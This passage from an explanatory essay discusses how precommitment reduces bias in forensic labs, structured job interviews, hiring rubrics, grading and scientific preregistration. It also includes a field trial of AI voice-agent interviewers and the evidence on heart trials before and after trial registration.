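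Laboratories can control information more easily, and some have begun to do so. Dror reports that the FBI Laboratory put more emphasis on a linear approach after Mayfield, at least partly because of the findings on circular reasoning. *Science serving justice* reports that Camilleri and colleagues developed and put into practice a tool that removes irrelevant case details before examiners see the evidence.

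These examples show that laboratories can adopt such procedures, but not that the procedures reduce errors. Errors are hard to measure in real cases because usually nobody knows for certain who left a print. A laboratory could measure them by slipping test prints from known people into the normal workload and comparing examiners' errors with and without sequential unmasking. Sequential unmasking should add only modest work per case where examiners already analyse the latent print first, since they would mainly have to write down that analysis and log later changes. It would add more work for a small laboratory with no spare person to hold back the case file.

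## Structured interviews

Employers can hide a name on a form, but an interviewer usually has to see or at least hear the applicant. A structured interview limits how the interviewer can use a first impression. It combines a rubric with precommitment, because the employer chooses the questions and scoring scales before meeting any applicants. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever seems useful and usually ends with a holistic judgement.

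### The parts of a structured interview

Many interviews that employers call structured have only some of these parts. A fully structured one works as follows:

1. The employer analyses the job and writes questions about the situations that matter most in it.
2. Interviewers ask every applicant the same questions in the same order.
3. Each question has a rating scale with anchors, which are short descriptions of a poor, a middling and a good answer.
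4. The interviewer scores each answer separately, before forming any overall rating.
5. A fixed formula, often a simple sum, combines the scores, which prevents shifting criteria.

Suppose the analysis of a customer-service job finds that staff often have to refuse refunds. One question might be: "Tell me about a time when you had to refuse a customer something they badly wanted. What did you do?" The scale could look like this, with 2 and 4 for answers that fall in between:

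| Score | Answer |
|---|---|
| 5 | Found out why the customer wanted it, explained the refusal, and offered a workable alternative |
| 3 | Stayed polite and explained the rule, but offered no alternative |
| 1 | Argued, gave no reason, or broke the rule to end the complaint |

With this scale, an applicant who describes quoting the rule and ending the call should get a 3, whether charming or dull. Scoring each answer straight away also prevents a brilliant later answer from raising its score.

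### Confident impressions from random answers

Unstructured interviews can leave interviewers confident even when they have learned nothing useful. In 1979 a new law forced the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to admit 50 more applicants, whom it had rejected largely because of unstructured interviews. By the end of their first year after medical school, these students had done as well as those the school had originally chosen. *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) describes this case and reports three studies of why people trust such interviews anyway.

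In the first study, 76 students each interviewed another student for 20 minutes and then predicted that student's grade average for one semester. The researchers also gave them the student's earlier grade average and told them it was the best statistical predictor. Some interviewers could ask only questions with two possible answers, and some of their interviewees secretly began answering at random halfway through. These interviewees answered yes if the last two words of the question began with letters from the same half of the alphabet, and no otherwise. "Do you like chemistry?" would get a yes, and "Do you enjoy studying?" a no.

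Interviewers were no less confident when the answers were random. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated their ability to "infer a lot about this person" at 2.85 on average, compared with 2.72 when the answers were true. Their predictions were not significantly worse either. Dana and colleagues think that people can fit almost any set of answers into a coherent story, and that interviewers who choose their own questions can keep asking until the answers fit.

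The interviews made predictions worse overall. Interviewers' predictions correlated with the actual grades at 0.31. When the same people predicted the grades of a student they had not interviewed, the correlation was 0.61. Using the earlier grades alone would have given 0.65. The likely reason is dilution, in which irrelevant details lead people to rely less on good evidence.

This harm did not recur in a second study, in which 64 students watched recorded interviews. Their predictions correlated with grades at 0.28 with an interview and 0.26 without one. The two studies together used only 15 grade averages, and the interviewers were not professionals, so the finding that interviews reduce accuracy is less certain than the finding about confidence. In the second study, 19 of the 32 people who had watched an entirely random interview thought its answers were genuine, even after learning that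 half the recordings were random. In a third study, 57% of 169 students said they would rather have a random interview than none when making a prediction.

### How well structured interviews predict performance

The best evidence on structured interviews, which Dana and colleagues did not test, comes from studies that compare interview scores with job performance, usually as rated by supervisors. For more than twenty years, psychologists relied on a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, which put the average validity of structured interviews at 0.51. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) argues that this estimate and many others were too high because of a mistake in correcting for range restriction.

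Range restriction means that the people in a study vary less than the applicants an employer chooses from. Suppose interview scores correlate with performance at 0.42 among all applicants, and a firm hires the half with the highest scores. The firm can measure performance only among those it hired. Their scores vary only about 60% as much as all applicants' scores, so the correlation among them falls to about 0.27. A standard formula can correct for this and recover the 0.42.

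In about 80% of studies, however, researchers interview or test people who already work for the employer and were hired by some other method. Suppose that method's scores correlate at 0.50 with scores in the new interview, and that the firm again hired half of its applicants. The employees' scores in the new interview then vary only about 8% less than all applicants' would, so the study needs little correction. Earlier reviews nevertheless took the amount of restriction from the few studies that reported it, which were mostly of the first kind, and applied it to all studies. If a study of existing employees found a correlation of 0.39, that correction would raise it to 0.58.

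The old estimate for structured interviews started from an average observed correlation of 0.28. Correcting for errors in supervisors' ratings raised it to 0.37, and correcting for range restriction raised it to 0.51. The reviewers had based the range restriction correction on 14 of their 245 studies. Sackett and colleagues dropped that correction and averaged the 0.37 with 0.45 from a newer review.

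| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Middle 80% of settings | Chance of picking the better of two applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.66 | 64% |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.49 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 to 0.39 | 56% |

The last column assumes that scores and performance both follow a normal distribution, in which case:

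chance of picking the better applicant = ½ + arcsin(validity) ÷ π

Compared with a coin toss, a structured interview gets 14 more choices between two applicants right in every hundred, and an unstructured one gets 6 more. The advantage grows when there are more applicants to choose from. An employer who hires the top scorer out of ten can expect someone 0.65 standard deviations better than the average applicant if the interviews are structured, and 0.29 better if they are unstructured.

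The validity of structured interviews varies widely between settings. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, suggest thinking of it as "0.42, plus or minus 0.24". At the bottom of that range, a structured interview predicts job performance no better than the average unstructured one. Design quality probably explains part of the spread, since some employers analyse the job and train their interviewers more carefully than others. Studies also differ in the jobs they cover and in what supervisors count as good performance.

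### The dispute over range restriction

Some researchers think Sackett's team has gone too far in the other direction. *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation Against Correcting* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) identifies conditions in which range restriction can be substantial even among existing employees. Sackett and colleagues agree that this can happen, but only if the original hiring method correlated above about 0.70 with the new one and the employer hired 10% of applicants or fewer. They consider it implausible that the average study met both conditions.

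In *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, Oh, Mendoza and Le cited a 1984 review that found similar correlations in studies of applicants and of existing employees. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *A reply to commentaries*, answered that the same review supports their side once the applicant studies are split by whether the employer used the test to hire. For cognitive tests, the average correlation was 0.34 among existing employees, 0.30 among applicants hired without the test, and 0.26 among those hired with it. One would expect this pattern if using a test to hire people restricts the range of scores.

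Other critics defended the old estimate for cognitive tests, which came from studies by the US Employment Service. That estimate relied on a calculation that applicants' scores varied about 50% more than employees' scores. When Sackett's team repeated the calculation with newer data on about 38,000 people, and adjusted it for the narrower range of people who apply for any one job, the difference was 6%.

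The reply is persuasive, but the dispute is hard to settle because most of the original studies don't report how the employees had been hired. The dispute matters less for interviews, because structured ones predict performance better than unstructured ones with the old corrections, the new ones, or none. The size of their advantage is still uncertain. Before any correction, the older review found average correlations of 0.28 for structured and 0.21 for unstructured interviews, while the newer one found 0.36 and 0.13. These comparisons are also between different employers, and those that structure their interviews may do other things better too.

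### The Israeli army's interview

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes redesigning the Israeli army's interview for new recruits in the 1950s, when he was a young lieutenant. Interviewers had been talking to each recruit for 15 to 20 minutes and forming a general impression, which was almost useless for predicting how the recruit would do.

Kahneman chose six traits, including responsibility and sociability, and wrote factual questions about each, such as how many jobs a recruit had held and how often he saw his friends. Interviewers had to score each trait from 1 to 5 before moving on to the next. They disliked this, and one complained that Kahneman was turning them into robots. As a compromise, he told them to finish the interview as instructed, then close their eyes, imagine the recruit as a soldier, and give one more score from 1 to 5.

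Several months later, the army compared the scores with commanding officers' evaluations. The sum of the six scores predicted performance much better than the old interview had. To Kahneman's surprise, the final intuitive score did just as well as the sum, so he gave the two equal weight in the formula. When he visited an army base about 45 years later, interviewers were still closing their eyes before giving the intuitive score.

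The old interview had relied on intuition and failed, so this result doesn't show that intuition works as well without the structure. The interviewers had just scored six traits, and their final impression probably drew on those scores. Adding the intuitive score helps only if it contains information that the sum of the trait scores lacks. For example, if the two scores each correlate with performance at 0.40 and with each other at 0.70, their average correlates with performance at 0.43. Kahneman's account doesn't include these correlations, and the army did not assign recruits to the old and new interviews at random, so the account is a useful illustration but not strong evidence.

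### Whether structure reduces bias

An interview can predict performance well and still be biased. Supervisors' ratings are the usual measure of performance, and if supervisors also favour attractive people, an interviewer who favours them will seem more accurate. Evidence on bias therefore has to come from studies that vary or measure irrelevant features such as attractiveness.

In *The Effects of the Structured Interview on Reducing Biases Against Pregnant Job Applicants*, Bragger and colleagues (2002) had people watch videotaped interviews with an applicant who was or was not pregnant. The viewers were biased against the pregnant applicant, but less so when the interview was structured. The viewers were not hiring anyone, so the experiment shows that structure can reduce this bias but not by how much in real hiring.

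A 2009 meta-analysis by Barrick, Shaffer and DeGrassi found that professional appearance and other kinds of self-presentation influenced interview ratings more than they predicted job performance, especially in unstructured interviews. Professional appearance includes choices such as clothing, so this is only indirect evidence about good looks.

Sackett and colleagues also report that the average gap between White and Black people's scores is 0.23 standard deviations in structured interviews, 0.32 in unstructured ones and 0.79 in cognitive tests. The smaller gap in structured interviews fits the idea that structure reduces bias, but a difference in scores does not measure bias. The two types of interview may also assess different qualities or attract different applicants.

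Anchored scales do not eliminate the halo effect. Bias can still affect scores on specific criteria, as with Brooks and colleagues' pitches, and an interviewer may give a likeable applicant's answer a 4 and an equally good answer from someone else a 3. An employer could reduce this risk by having a second person score a written transcript without the applicant's name, although what applicants say often contains clues about their age, sex or background.

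### Interviews by an AI voice agent

An AI interviewer can ask the same questions in thousands of interviews without skipping any. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested one at a recruitment company that hires customer-service staff in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025, they randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human and AI interviewers used the same guide, which listed up to 14 topics and allowed follow-up questions. Human recruiters scored all the interviews and decided whom to hire based on the interview and a language and reasoning test.

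| Outcome | Human interviewer (13,557 applications) | AI interviewer (40,103 applications) |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |
| Still employed after a month, among those who started | 82% | 82% |

The differences in the first three rows are too large to be due to chance. Of the company's recruiters, 61% had predicted that the AI's interviews would be worse. The AI interviews led to more offers and more people starting work, and the last row, calculated from the same data, shows that about the same share of those who started were still there after a month. A month is a short time, but a later version of *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) also finds no fall in the productivity of the people hired.

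They attribute the result partly to consistency, since the AI covered 6.8 topics on average and the human recruiters 5.5. That comparison is not entirely fair to the recruiters, who ended about 25% of their interviews early because the applicant didn't meet a requirement, such as living close enough. The AI did so in about 7% of its interviews.

The trial also changed who did the scoring. Recruiters scored their own interviews in the human group, but in the AI group they scored the AI's interviews from a recording and transcript. They gave the AI's interviews slightly higher scores (2.01 against 1.90 out of 3) but relied on those scores less when deciding whom to hire. The extra offers could therefore come from better interviews, from having someone other than the interviewer score them, or from both. A third group, in which one recruiter scored interviews conducted by another, would help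 distinguish these explanations.

In a survey after the interviews, 3.3% of applicants in the AI group said they felt discriminated against because of their gender, compared with 6.0% in the human group. Only 14% of those invited completed the survey, and it measured applicants' perceptions, not recruiters' decisions. When applicants could choose, 78% picked the AI, and these applicants had slightly lower test scores than those who picked a human.

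The AI had technical failures in 7% of interviews, and in another 5% the applicant refused to talk to it. The AI reached applicants sooner, but recruiters took longer to review its interviews, so the typical hire started work 22 days after applying, compared with 19 days with a human interviewer. After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory position at the company. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, he cautions that voice AI is, for now, probably best suited to structured jobs that employers fill in large numbers.

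Other AI interviews may lose more applicants. *Better Together* (2025) tested whether recruiters choose better when they can read a report on a structured AI interview. The researchers invited all 4,323 applicants for four jobs to such an interview, and only 1,108 completed it.

Employers also use AI to assess the answers. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a field experiment where applicants submit their interview answers online without talking to anyone. An AI that scores people needs more checks than one that only asks questions, because it can reward applicants for conversing fluently even when their way of speaking has nothing to do with the job. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, recommends testing whether the AI gives equivalent answers the same score and whether its scores predict an outcome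 the employer has good reason to care about.

### Costs and resistance

Most of the work in a structured interview is preparation, which includes analysing the job, writing the questions and anchors, and training the interviewers. If preparation takes 20 hours, that is four hours per applicant when there are five applicants, but six minutes when there are 200. A small employer with one vacancy may do better to borrow questions written for a similar job than to hold an informal interview.

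Fixed questions can also miss something important that nobody thought to ask about. Dana and colleagues acknowledge that an unstructured interview could in theory help an employer who cares most about avoiding a few disastrous hires, but they doubt that interviewers can tell real warning signs from false alarms. One compromise is to allow follow-up questions within each topic, as the company in the Philippines did, and to have interviewers note anything unexpected separately from the scores.

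Applicants who learn the questions in advance can rehearse their answers or borrow someone else's story. Coaching may make an applicant better at the job, for example by teaching them how to handle an angry customer, but it becomes a problem when a polished story scores well whether or not it is true. Employers can make faking harder by asking for details that are difficult to invent and by rotating several questions on the same topic, but those questions must be equally difficult.

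Managers' reluctance may be the biggest obstacle to structured interviews. Research cited by Dana and colleagues found that human-resources executives trusted unstructured interviews more than other methods, even when they knew that the evidence favoured structured ones. Applicants often prefer unstructured interviews too. *Novice Interviewees' Faulty Beliefs about Interview Structure* (Bonaccio and Powell, 2020) reports on focus groups with 33 inexperienced interviewees, who tended to think that structure hurt their chances. Kahneman's compromise, which lets interviewers give an intuitive rating only after they have scored everything else, could help win them over.

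## Hiring and grading criteria fixed in advance

A structured interview combines several safeguards, so its success does not show how much comes from fixing the criteria in advance. The reason for fixing them is easiest to see with two applicants who have opposite strengths. Suppose that two people apply to be a town's police chief. Applicant A scores 9 out of 10 for street experience and 5 for education, while applicant B scores 5 and 8. If experience gets a weight of w and education gets the rest, their totals are:

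- A: 9w + 5(1 − w) = 5 + 4w
- B: 5w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 3w

A wins whenever w is above 3/7, or about 43%.

| Weight of experience | A's total | B's total | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.8 | 7.4 | B |
| 40% | 6.6 | 6.8 | B |
| 50% | 7.0 | 6.5 | A |
| 80% | 8.2 | 5.6 | A |

An evaluator who prefers B can argue that a police chief is mainly an administrator and give experience 40% of the weight, while one who prefers A can argue that the two criteria are equally important. Both positions sound reasonable, and neither requires changing a score.

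Even a little freedom over the weights can produce a noticeable bias. Suppose that the two scores are independent and vary equally, and that any weight from 40% to 60% would pass as reasonable. An evaluator could then justify choosing either applicant in about 13% of pairs. If men and women are equally good on average, and the evaluator always uses this freedom to pick the man, men will win about 56% of their contests with women. With weights from 30% to 70%, they will win about 62%. Extra criteria add more freedom. With five independent criteria and no limits on the weights, an evaluator could justify either choice in about 94% of pairs, because only an applicant who is better on all five is sure to win.

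### The police chief experiments

Uhlmann and Cohen (2005), in *Constructed Criteria*, tested whether people shift criteria in this way. In their first experiment, the one Axt and colleagues cite, 73 students evaluated a male or female applicant for police chief who was either streetwise or well educated. The students rated "educated" traits as more important for the job when the male applicant had them than when he lacked them, but they did not do the same for the female applicant. They saw the man and the woman as having the same strengths, so the bias was in their criteria and not in their ratings of the applicants.

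People who shifted the criteria in the man's favour also tended to consider themselves more objective, perhaps because having a job-related reason for a choice makes it feel impartial. An evaluator's confidence in being fair is therefore a poor reason to skip the safeguard.

In the third experiment, with 117 people, some participants had to commit to hiring criteria before they learned whether the applicant was a man or a woman. The men's average ratings of the applicants were:

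| Procedure | Male applicant | Female applicant | Man's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prior commitment | 6.06 | 4.53 | 1.53 |
| Criteria fixed first | 5.07 | 5.31 | −0.24 |

Committing to criteria in advance appears to have removed the whole bias, but the groups were small. Dividing the 117 participants by their own sex, the applicant's sex and the procedure leaves about 15 in each group, if the groups were equal. The p-value was 0.04, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Even if the true effect were as large as the estimate, a repeat study of the same size would produce a p-value below that threshold only about 54% of the time.

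Participants also chose their criteria before learning the applicant's sex, so the procedure combined precommitment with temporary blinding. Someone who already knows which applicant is the man could commit to criteria that suit him.

### A larger replication

Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, including Uhlmann, repeated the research with a larger sample in *Creative destruction in science* (2020). They combined materials from the first police chief experiment with some from a 2007 study, in which Uhlmann and Cohen had found that making people feel objective led them to rely more on sexist beliefs.

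The original findings did not replicate. Male evaluators favoured the female applicant by 0.13 standard deviations, and female evaluators had no consistent preference. The male evaluators' preference was small: if one man rated the woman and another rated the man, the woman would get the higher rating about 54% of the time. Across all participants, the applicant's sex had no effect on the hiring criteria. Participants who considered themselves highly objective did adjust the criteria, but in favour of women. Of the 194 researchers who forecast the results, 184 expected male evaluators to favour the man.

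Tierney and colleagues think the best explanation is that participants have become familiar with such studies. Those who had taken part in a similar study before were more likely to favour women, perhaps because they guessed the new study's purpose and did not want to look sexist. People who strongly rejected sexist beliefs also favoured women more, so a change in attitudes since the original experiments may also have contributed. Grens, in *Bias in Hiring Female STEM Faculty*, reports a similar result from a 2015 hiring simulation, in which science and engineering faculty preferred female applicants by two to one.

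If participants were trying not to look sexist, the replication is weak evidence of how employers behave when nobody is studying them. The same is true of the original experiments, which also used imaginary applicants. The larger study is therefore good evidence against relying on the 2005 result, but it does not show that real employers favour women.

The replication did not include the condition in which people fixed their criteria first, so it did not directly test that finding. But if evaluators do not shift the criteria to favour men on average, fixing the criteria in advance will not change the average gap between men and women, although it may still stop some evaluators from favouring one sex.

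### Committing to a standard of evidence

Precommitment has had a better test outside hiring. Ebersole's doctoral dissertation, *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs* (2019), includes an experiment on how parents and people who expected to become parents judge research on child care. Participants read about studies comparing home care with day care. The studies used either random assignment or statistical matching, which compares similar children whose parents made different choices. Some participants had to say which method they considered more valid before they learned the results.

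Participants who had not committed to criteria in advance tended to reject the methods and findings of a study that contradicted their beliefs about child care. Among those who had committed, prior beliefs did not predict how they rated the studies. They also changed their beliefs more in response to the evidence.

Ebersole found a related effect in experiments with a difficult anagram task. People who predicted their performance beforehand were further off, and changed their opinion of their verbal ability more, than people who reported their predictions afterwards. People who report a prediction only after seeing the result can move it closer to that result, which leaves them with less to learn from.

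Removing the influence of prior beliefs does not always make a judgement more accurate. Someone with strong evidence that home care is better has some reason to suspect a flaw in a study that finds the opposite, and Tierney's team accepts that this suspicion may be rational. It is less reasonable for that person to change their view of which research method is better in general, since that should not depend on which side one study supports.

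Tierney and colleagues reanalysed the child-care data to separate what people believed from what they wanted to be true. The most informative participants believed that home care was better but used day care or expected to. They judged the studies according to their beliefs, not their hopes. Because the experiment found no wishful thinking, it could not show whether commitment protects against it. This limits how far its results apply to hiring, where an evaluator may simply want a particular person to get the job.

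The example with two applicants shows that leaving the weights open makes favouritism possible, and Ebersole's experiment shows that committing to criteria in advance can stop people from adjusting a standard to suit a conclusion. The claim that employers redefine a police chief's job to favour men is now doubtful. The claim that fixing hiring criteria removes sex discrimination rests mainly on the 117 people in the 2005 experiment. When bias affects the ratings instead of the criteria, commitment may have no effect, as with the attractive applicants to Axt and colleagues' honour society.

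### The same pupil's writing on two scales

Schools can fix criteria for their teachers by giving them a rubric. Quinn (2020), in *Experimental Evidence on Teachers' Racial Bias in Student Evaluation*, tested this with 1,549 American teachers. Each graded a short account of a weekend, supposedly written by a boy in second grade (aged about seven). The boy's brother was called Dashawn in one version and Connor in the other, to suggest that the writer was Black or White. The versions were otherwise identical, and each teacher was randomly assigned one.

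Each teacher graded the writing twice. The first scale had seven options, from "far below grade level" to "far above grade level", but did not define them. The second was a rubric with four options describing how well the boy had recounted an event. The results come from Education Next's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading*, which is Quinn's own account of the experiment:

| Scale and passing grade | White writer | Black writer | Gap |
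|---|---|---|---|
| Vague scale: at grade level or above | 35% | about 30% | 4.7 points |
| Rubric: recounts an event with some detail, or better | about 37% | about 37% | about 0 |

In exploratory comparisons, the gap on the vague scale was about 8 points among White teachers and 7 among women, while teachers of colour and men showed no clear bias. Teachers' measured racial attitudes did not predict how biased their grades were, so a school could not have used those measures to identify the teachers who needed a rubric.

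The experiment is less conclusive than the table suggests. If half the teachers saw each version, a simple calculation gives 95% confidence intervals for the gap of about 0 to 9 points on the vague scale and about −5 to 5 points with the rubric. The intervals overlap, so the rubric may have reduced the gap by much less than 4.7 points. However, the same teachers used both scales, so the comparison is somewhat more precise than the separate intervals indicate.

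The teachers always used the rubric second. Some may have tried to stay consistent with their first grade, which would hide part of the rubric's benefit, while others may have reconsidered a low grade. Randomising the order would have helped separate the effect of the rubric from that of grading twice. The scales also had different numbers of options, which Quinn acknowledges could have affected how much bias the experiment detected.

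The rubric covered only one narrow skill. It left out spelling, grammar, organisation and creativity, which a teacher using the vague scale could count and weight freely. The rubric may have reduced bias because its levels were clear, because it prevented teachers from shifting the weights, or because teachers had an easier question to answer. A school that wants a grade to reflect all these skills would need a longer rubric, which the experiment did not test.

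Clearly defined rubric levels probably matter. A teacher can check "recounts an event with some detail" against the text, but Brooks and colleagues' "logical" rating, which was higher when the voice was a man's, left much more to the listener's judgment.

It is also uncertain how much bias rubrics could remove in ordinary classrooms, where teachers know their pupils. ASCD's *Can Rubrics Reduce Grading Bias?* (2025) describes a review of 37 studies of grading bias from around the world. Their findings varied, and became less consistent when researchers used more sophisticated methods. The teachers in Quinn's experiment had no training in the rubric and no time limit. Education Next cites earlier research suggesting that rubrics do not make grades more reliable unless teachers learn how to use them.

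### Rubrics in university hiring

The evidence from real hiring is thinner. *Can rubrics combat gender bias in faculty hiring?* (2022) studied an engineering department at an American research university before and after it introduced rubrics. One of the nine people hired before the change was a woman, compared with three of the nine hired after. If the four women had been distributed at random among the 18 hires, at least three would have been hired after the change about 29% of the time. The study says that the rubrics cannot take full credit for the increase. It also found bias against women in some of the rubric scores and in the written comments, but still recommends using rubrics.

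Culpepper and White-Lewis (2023) point out that little evidence supports the supposed benefits of rubrics in faculty hiring, and that the studies with positive results combined rubrics with other measures to make hiring more inclusive. A university could learn more by having two committees score the same applications, one with a rubric and one without. Counting hires alone would take many years to show whether rubrics help, because a department makes so few.

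### When the fixed criteria are wrong

The main drawback of fixing criteria early is that they may be wrong, and the evaluator will then apply the mistake to everyone. How much this matters depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose that performance in a job depends 30% on experience and 70% on education, and that the two vary equally and independently among applicants. An employer who measures both perfectly but weights them equally will still pick the better of two applicants about 88% of the time. One who reverses the weights will do so about 76% of the time. If a job depends equally on three independent qualities and the employer forgets one, the better applicant will be picked about 80% of the time. Equal weights are therefore a fairly safe choice when nobody knows the right ones, and checking that no important quality is missing deserves more effort than refining the weights.

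Some omissions from the criteria become obvious only when the applications arrive. An applicant for police chief may have run a successful programme against domestic violence, experience that nobody had thought to include. Ignoring it could mean rejecting the best person, but adding a criterion then lets evaluators favour someone they already like. People who rate AI outputs have a similar problem, because reading the outputs changes their idea of what a good one is.

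Employers can reduce the risk that fixed criteria miss something important by testing a draft on applications from an earlier vacancy and revising it before they open the new applications. If something important still comes up, the employer can add it as long as the evaluators rescore every applicant and record the results with and without it. Anyone reviewing the decision can then see whether the change altered who was chosen. Readers can make a similar check when scientists who preregistered an analysis report an unplanned one separately. The safeguard is stronger if the person who decides whether to add the criterion doesn't know which applicant it would help.

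### Criteria that favour a group

Precommitment prevents an evaluator from tailoring the criteria to one applicant, but not from choosing criteria that favour a group. Suppose that men who apply to be police chief average 1 point more than women for street experience, and women average 1 point more for education. With equal weights, the two groups have the same average score. If the employer decides before anyone applies to weight experience at 80% and education at 20%, men average 0.6 points more. The employer need not intend this advantage, and applying the weights consistently does not correct it.

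Hiring criteria are hard to challenge when they look relevant to the job. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) describes research on employers who consider applicants' caring responsibilities because these might prevent them from working overtime. People judged the fairness of such decisions more by whether the responsibilities were relevant to the job than by whether the applicant could control them. The criterion may be justified if the job requires overtime, but it excludes carers for little benefit if overtime is rarely needed.

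Blair-Loy, Reynders and Cech argue in *Productivity metrics and hiring rubrics are warped by cultural schemas of merit* that scientists' shared ideas of what a good scientist is like distort both the design of rubrics and how evaluators use them to score candidates. If so, a committee could agree on its criteria in advance, apply them exactly, and still undervalue some good candidates.

Once an employer has announced the criteria, people also come to feel entitled to the result. Sturm and Guinier describe the standard complaint against affirmative action, in which a White man scores several points higher on a police or fire service exam and interview but loses the job to a woman or a person of colour. He argues that he has more merit and that fairness entitles him to the job. His claim about merit depends on whether those few points predict better work, while his claim about fairness depends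 more on what the employer promised. Fixing the criteria in advance strengthens the fairness claim even when the merit claim is weak, so employers have a reason to check whether an exam predicts job performance before relying on it.

An employer can check for some of these problems before a vacancy opens by scoring past applicants under several reasonable sets of weights. If about the same share of women would be selected under each set, the choice of weights has little effect on the balance between men and women. If the share varies a lot, the employer needs good evidence that the chosen weights predict job performance. This check would not reveal a criterion that every set includes but the job does not need, so the employer also has to examine each criterion separately.

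## Preregistration of scientific studies

Scientists can shift their criteria as easily as employers can, by deciding after they see the data which result counts as a success. Preregistration is a form of precommitment in which scientists publish a dated record of their hypotheses and planned analyses before they see the results.

Suppose a drug does nothing, and a researcher compares treated and untreated patients on several outcomes, such as pain, sleep and blood pressure. Each test of a useless drug has a 5% chance of producing a p-value below the usual 0.05 threshold. If the researcher tests k independent outcomes:

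chance of at least one false positive = 1 − 0.95ᵏ

Outcomes measured in the same patients usually correlate with one another, which lowers the chance but leaves it far above 5%:

| Outcomes tested | Chance of a false positive, independent outcomes | Chance if every pair correlates at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 18% |
| 10 | 40% | 29% |
| 20 | 64% | 42% |

Besides choosing among outcomes, the researcher can leave out unusual patients, add control variables, or keep recruiting until the result is significant. A two-sided test looks for an effect in either direction, and even switching to a one-sided test in the direction of the observed effect doubles the false-positive rate to 10%. Trying analyses until one is significant is called p-hacking. It need not be dishonest, since a researcher who finds an effect on sleep may sincerely come to think that sleep was always the outcome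 that mattered.

Readers can correct for multiple tests if they know how many there were, as Pallesen did with the orchestra results, but not if the researcher measured ten outcomes and reported only one.

### Three ways to commit

The simplest remedy is a preregistered analysis plan:

1. Before collecting data, the researchers write down the hypothesis, the primary (main) outcome, the number of participants, the rules for excluding any of them, and the statistical test.
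2. They upload the plan to a public registry, which records the date.
3. They collect the data and run the planned analysis.
4. They report every planned result and label any later ideas as unplanned.

With one primary outcome and one test, the chance of a false positive is 5% again. The researchers can still explore the other nine outcomes, but readers will know that a striking result there needs a new study to confirm it.

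Preregistering a study doesn't stop a journal from rejecting it because it found no effect. If journals prefer significant results, publication bias follows, and readers see too many false positives and too few null results. Registered reports address this by starting peer review before the study. The researchers submit their introduction, methods and analysis plan, and reviewers can ask for changes while there is still time to make them. If the journal approves the plan, it commits to publishing the study whatever the result. After the study, reviewers check that the researchers followed the plan, explained any departures and drew conclusions that fit the data. The journal can still reject the paper if the study went badly wrong. An article in the European Journal of Parapsychology proposed almost the same procedure in 1975.

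Physicists often can't plan an analysis completely, because they discover faults in their equipment only by looking at the data. Many of them use blind analysis, which shows them the data but hides the answer:

1. A program adds a secret number to the quantity that the team wants to measure.
2. The team develops its method on the shifted data, looking for faults and estimating the likely error.
3. The team declares the method final.
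4. Somebody reveals the secret number, and the team subtracts it and publishes the result.

Suppose earlier experiments put a quantity at 5.0, and the new data would give 5.4. A program adds a hidden 1.3, so the team sees 6.7. If someone proposes a correction that lowers the result by 0.3, nobody on the team can tell whether it moves the answer towards 5.0 or away from it, so they have to judge the correction on its merits. In the Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab, an American physics laboratory, people outside the team kept the exact frequency of the experiment's main clock secret until the analysis was complete. A medical team could similarly label its two groups of patients A and B and analyse the data without knowing which group received the drug.

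### Heart trials before and after registration

ClinicalTrials.gov, the main American registry of medical trials, opened to the public in 2000. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) compared large trials published before and after that date. Their sample was 55 trials of drugs or supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publishing them, and none of the earlier ones.

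In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome. If the investigators had been free to call that outcome the main one, about half of the later trials would have looked successful, almost the same share as before 2000. Some of the 12 benefits may be real. A useless treatment has a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial on any one outcome, so each trial would have needed about 26 independent outcomes to produce that many successes by chance.

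Kaplan and Irvin also considered other explanations for the decline. Placebo comparisons were about as common in the later trials (64%) as in the earlier ones (60%), so the later trials did not use tougher comparisons. Industry sponsorship can't easily explain the decline either, because one would expect companies to push for favourable results. But ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute had become more involved in designing and running the trials.

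A shift to primary outcomes that are harder to improve may explain some of the decline, but not most of it. By a rough count from Kaplan and Irvin's tables, 16 of the earlier trials used a measurement such as blood pressure or the width of an artery as their primary outcome, compared with 4 of the later ones. Such measurements are often easier to improve than survival. But even among the trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, the number that found a benefit fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

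Timing is a bigger problem for the idea that registration caused the decline. Of the 25 later trials, 18 were first funded before 2000, so their investigators probably registered them partway through. Registration could still have stopped them from changing the primary outcome after seeing the results, but it can't have shaped the original design. Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the decline. Their comparison makes selective reporting a plausible cause of many of the earlier successes, but it can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000.

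### Positive results in registered reports

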